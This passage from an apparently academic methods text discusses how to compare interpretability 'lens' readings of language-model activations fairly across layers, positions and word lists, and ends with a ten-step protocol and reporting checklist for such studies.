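The simplest way to equalise the search is to take only one reading from each condition. Braun and colleagues do this for their measure of uncertainty. They use the J-lens to turn lists of words such as "ambiguous" and "doubtless" into directions, then measure how closely an activation aligns with them. The choice of layer raises the same problem for this alignment measure as it does for ranks.

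They read every model about two-thirds of the way through (layer 40 of 60, layer 42 of 64 and layer 27 of 40). They based this depth on Gurnee and colleagues' earlier results, so the choice didn't depend on the new data. They also fixed the position at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, so a long response isn't searched at more positions than a short one.

The word lists differ greatly in length. For Gemma 4, each kind of uncertainty has 12 to 15 words and each opposite list has 74 to 95. The longer lists don't get more chances, because Braun and colleagues average the directions of the words in each list instead of keeping the best.

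Within groups of similar length, the alignment score alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 in the three models. Combining it with the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions raised the AUROC to 0.68 to 0.71, higher than any of the comparison methods. A fixed layer was therefore good enough for predicting wrong answers.

Braun and colleagues then repeated the analysis at every layer, using one of their three random seeds. The alignment score varied substantially with depth and was best in the middle to late layers. This check shows how much the score depends on the choice of layer, but the main results still use the layer chosen beforehand. On Qwen3.5, they also replaced the J-lens with the R-lens. The two lenses gave similar curves, and the early layers did not improve.

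But a fixed depth can miss the signal. Two-thirds of the way through the models that Ni and Zou studied is about layer 21 in Qwen3.5-4B, 43 in Qwen3.6-27B, 28 in Gemma and 21 in Llama. Only the Llama layer falls inside the band they chose. A researcher who read one layer at that depth would probably have found less of the bridge in the other three models, and could have wrongly concluded that Llama differs from them. If researchers have no good evidence about depth, it is safer to choose a band for each model on development items, using the same rule for all of them.

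### A protocol

The following steps combine these designs. Someone using a single fixed layer, position and word form can skip step 5.

1. Write down the claim and the conditions it compares. A claim that a word appears somewhere in the network needs a different search from a claim that it appears earlier in one model than in another.
2. List every choice that could produce a hit: layers, positions, variants, candidate answers, the threshold, prompt wordings and sampled answers. Fix as many as possible.
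3. Choose several foils for each item before looking at any ranks. Match them to the target in kind, commonness and number of variants, and remove shared tokens from both sides.
4. Divide the items into development and test sets so that no target appears in both.
5. On the development items, choose the remaining settings. Let each condition choose from the same number of options by the same rule.
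6. Save the settings, the word lists, the exclusion rules and the analysis code in a dated file.
7. Run the targets and the foils through the same search on the test items, separately for every condition.
8. Correct each condition's hit rate with its own foils, then compare the corrected rates.
9. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole targets, such as all questions about Spain together. If the score still keeps the best of several ranks, repeat that step in every shuffle or resample.
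10. Repeat the analysis with other thresholds and layers, and report these results without replacing the main one.

If something goes wrong after step 7 and the researcher changes a setting, the test items become development items. The researcher should then either use new test items or call the result exploratory.

To let readers judge whether the search was equal, a paper should report:

- the number of layers, positions, variants and candidate answers in each condition, with the range if it varies between items
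- the raw hit rates of targets and foils in every condition, as well as the difference
- how many foils or random controls there were, which pool they came from and how much their scores varied
- every setting chosen from data, the number of alternatives and the items used to choose it
- the number of items excluded from each condition, and why
- the results at every layer and at several thresholds, for all the lenses or models compared
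- any change to the plan, with its reason and whether it came before or after the test results.
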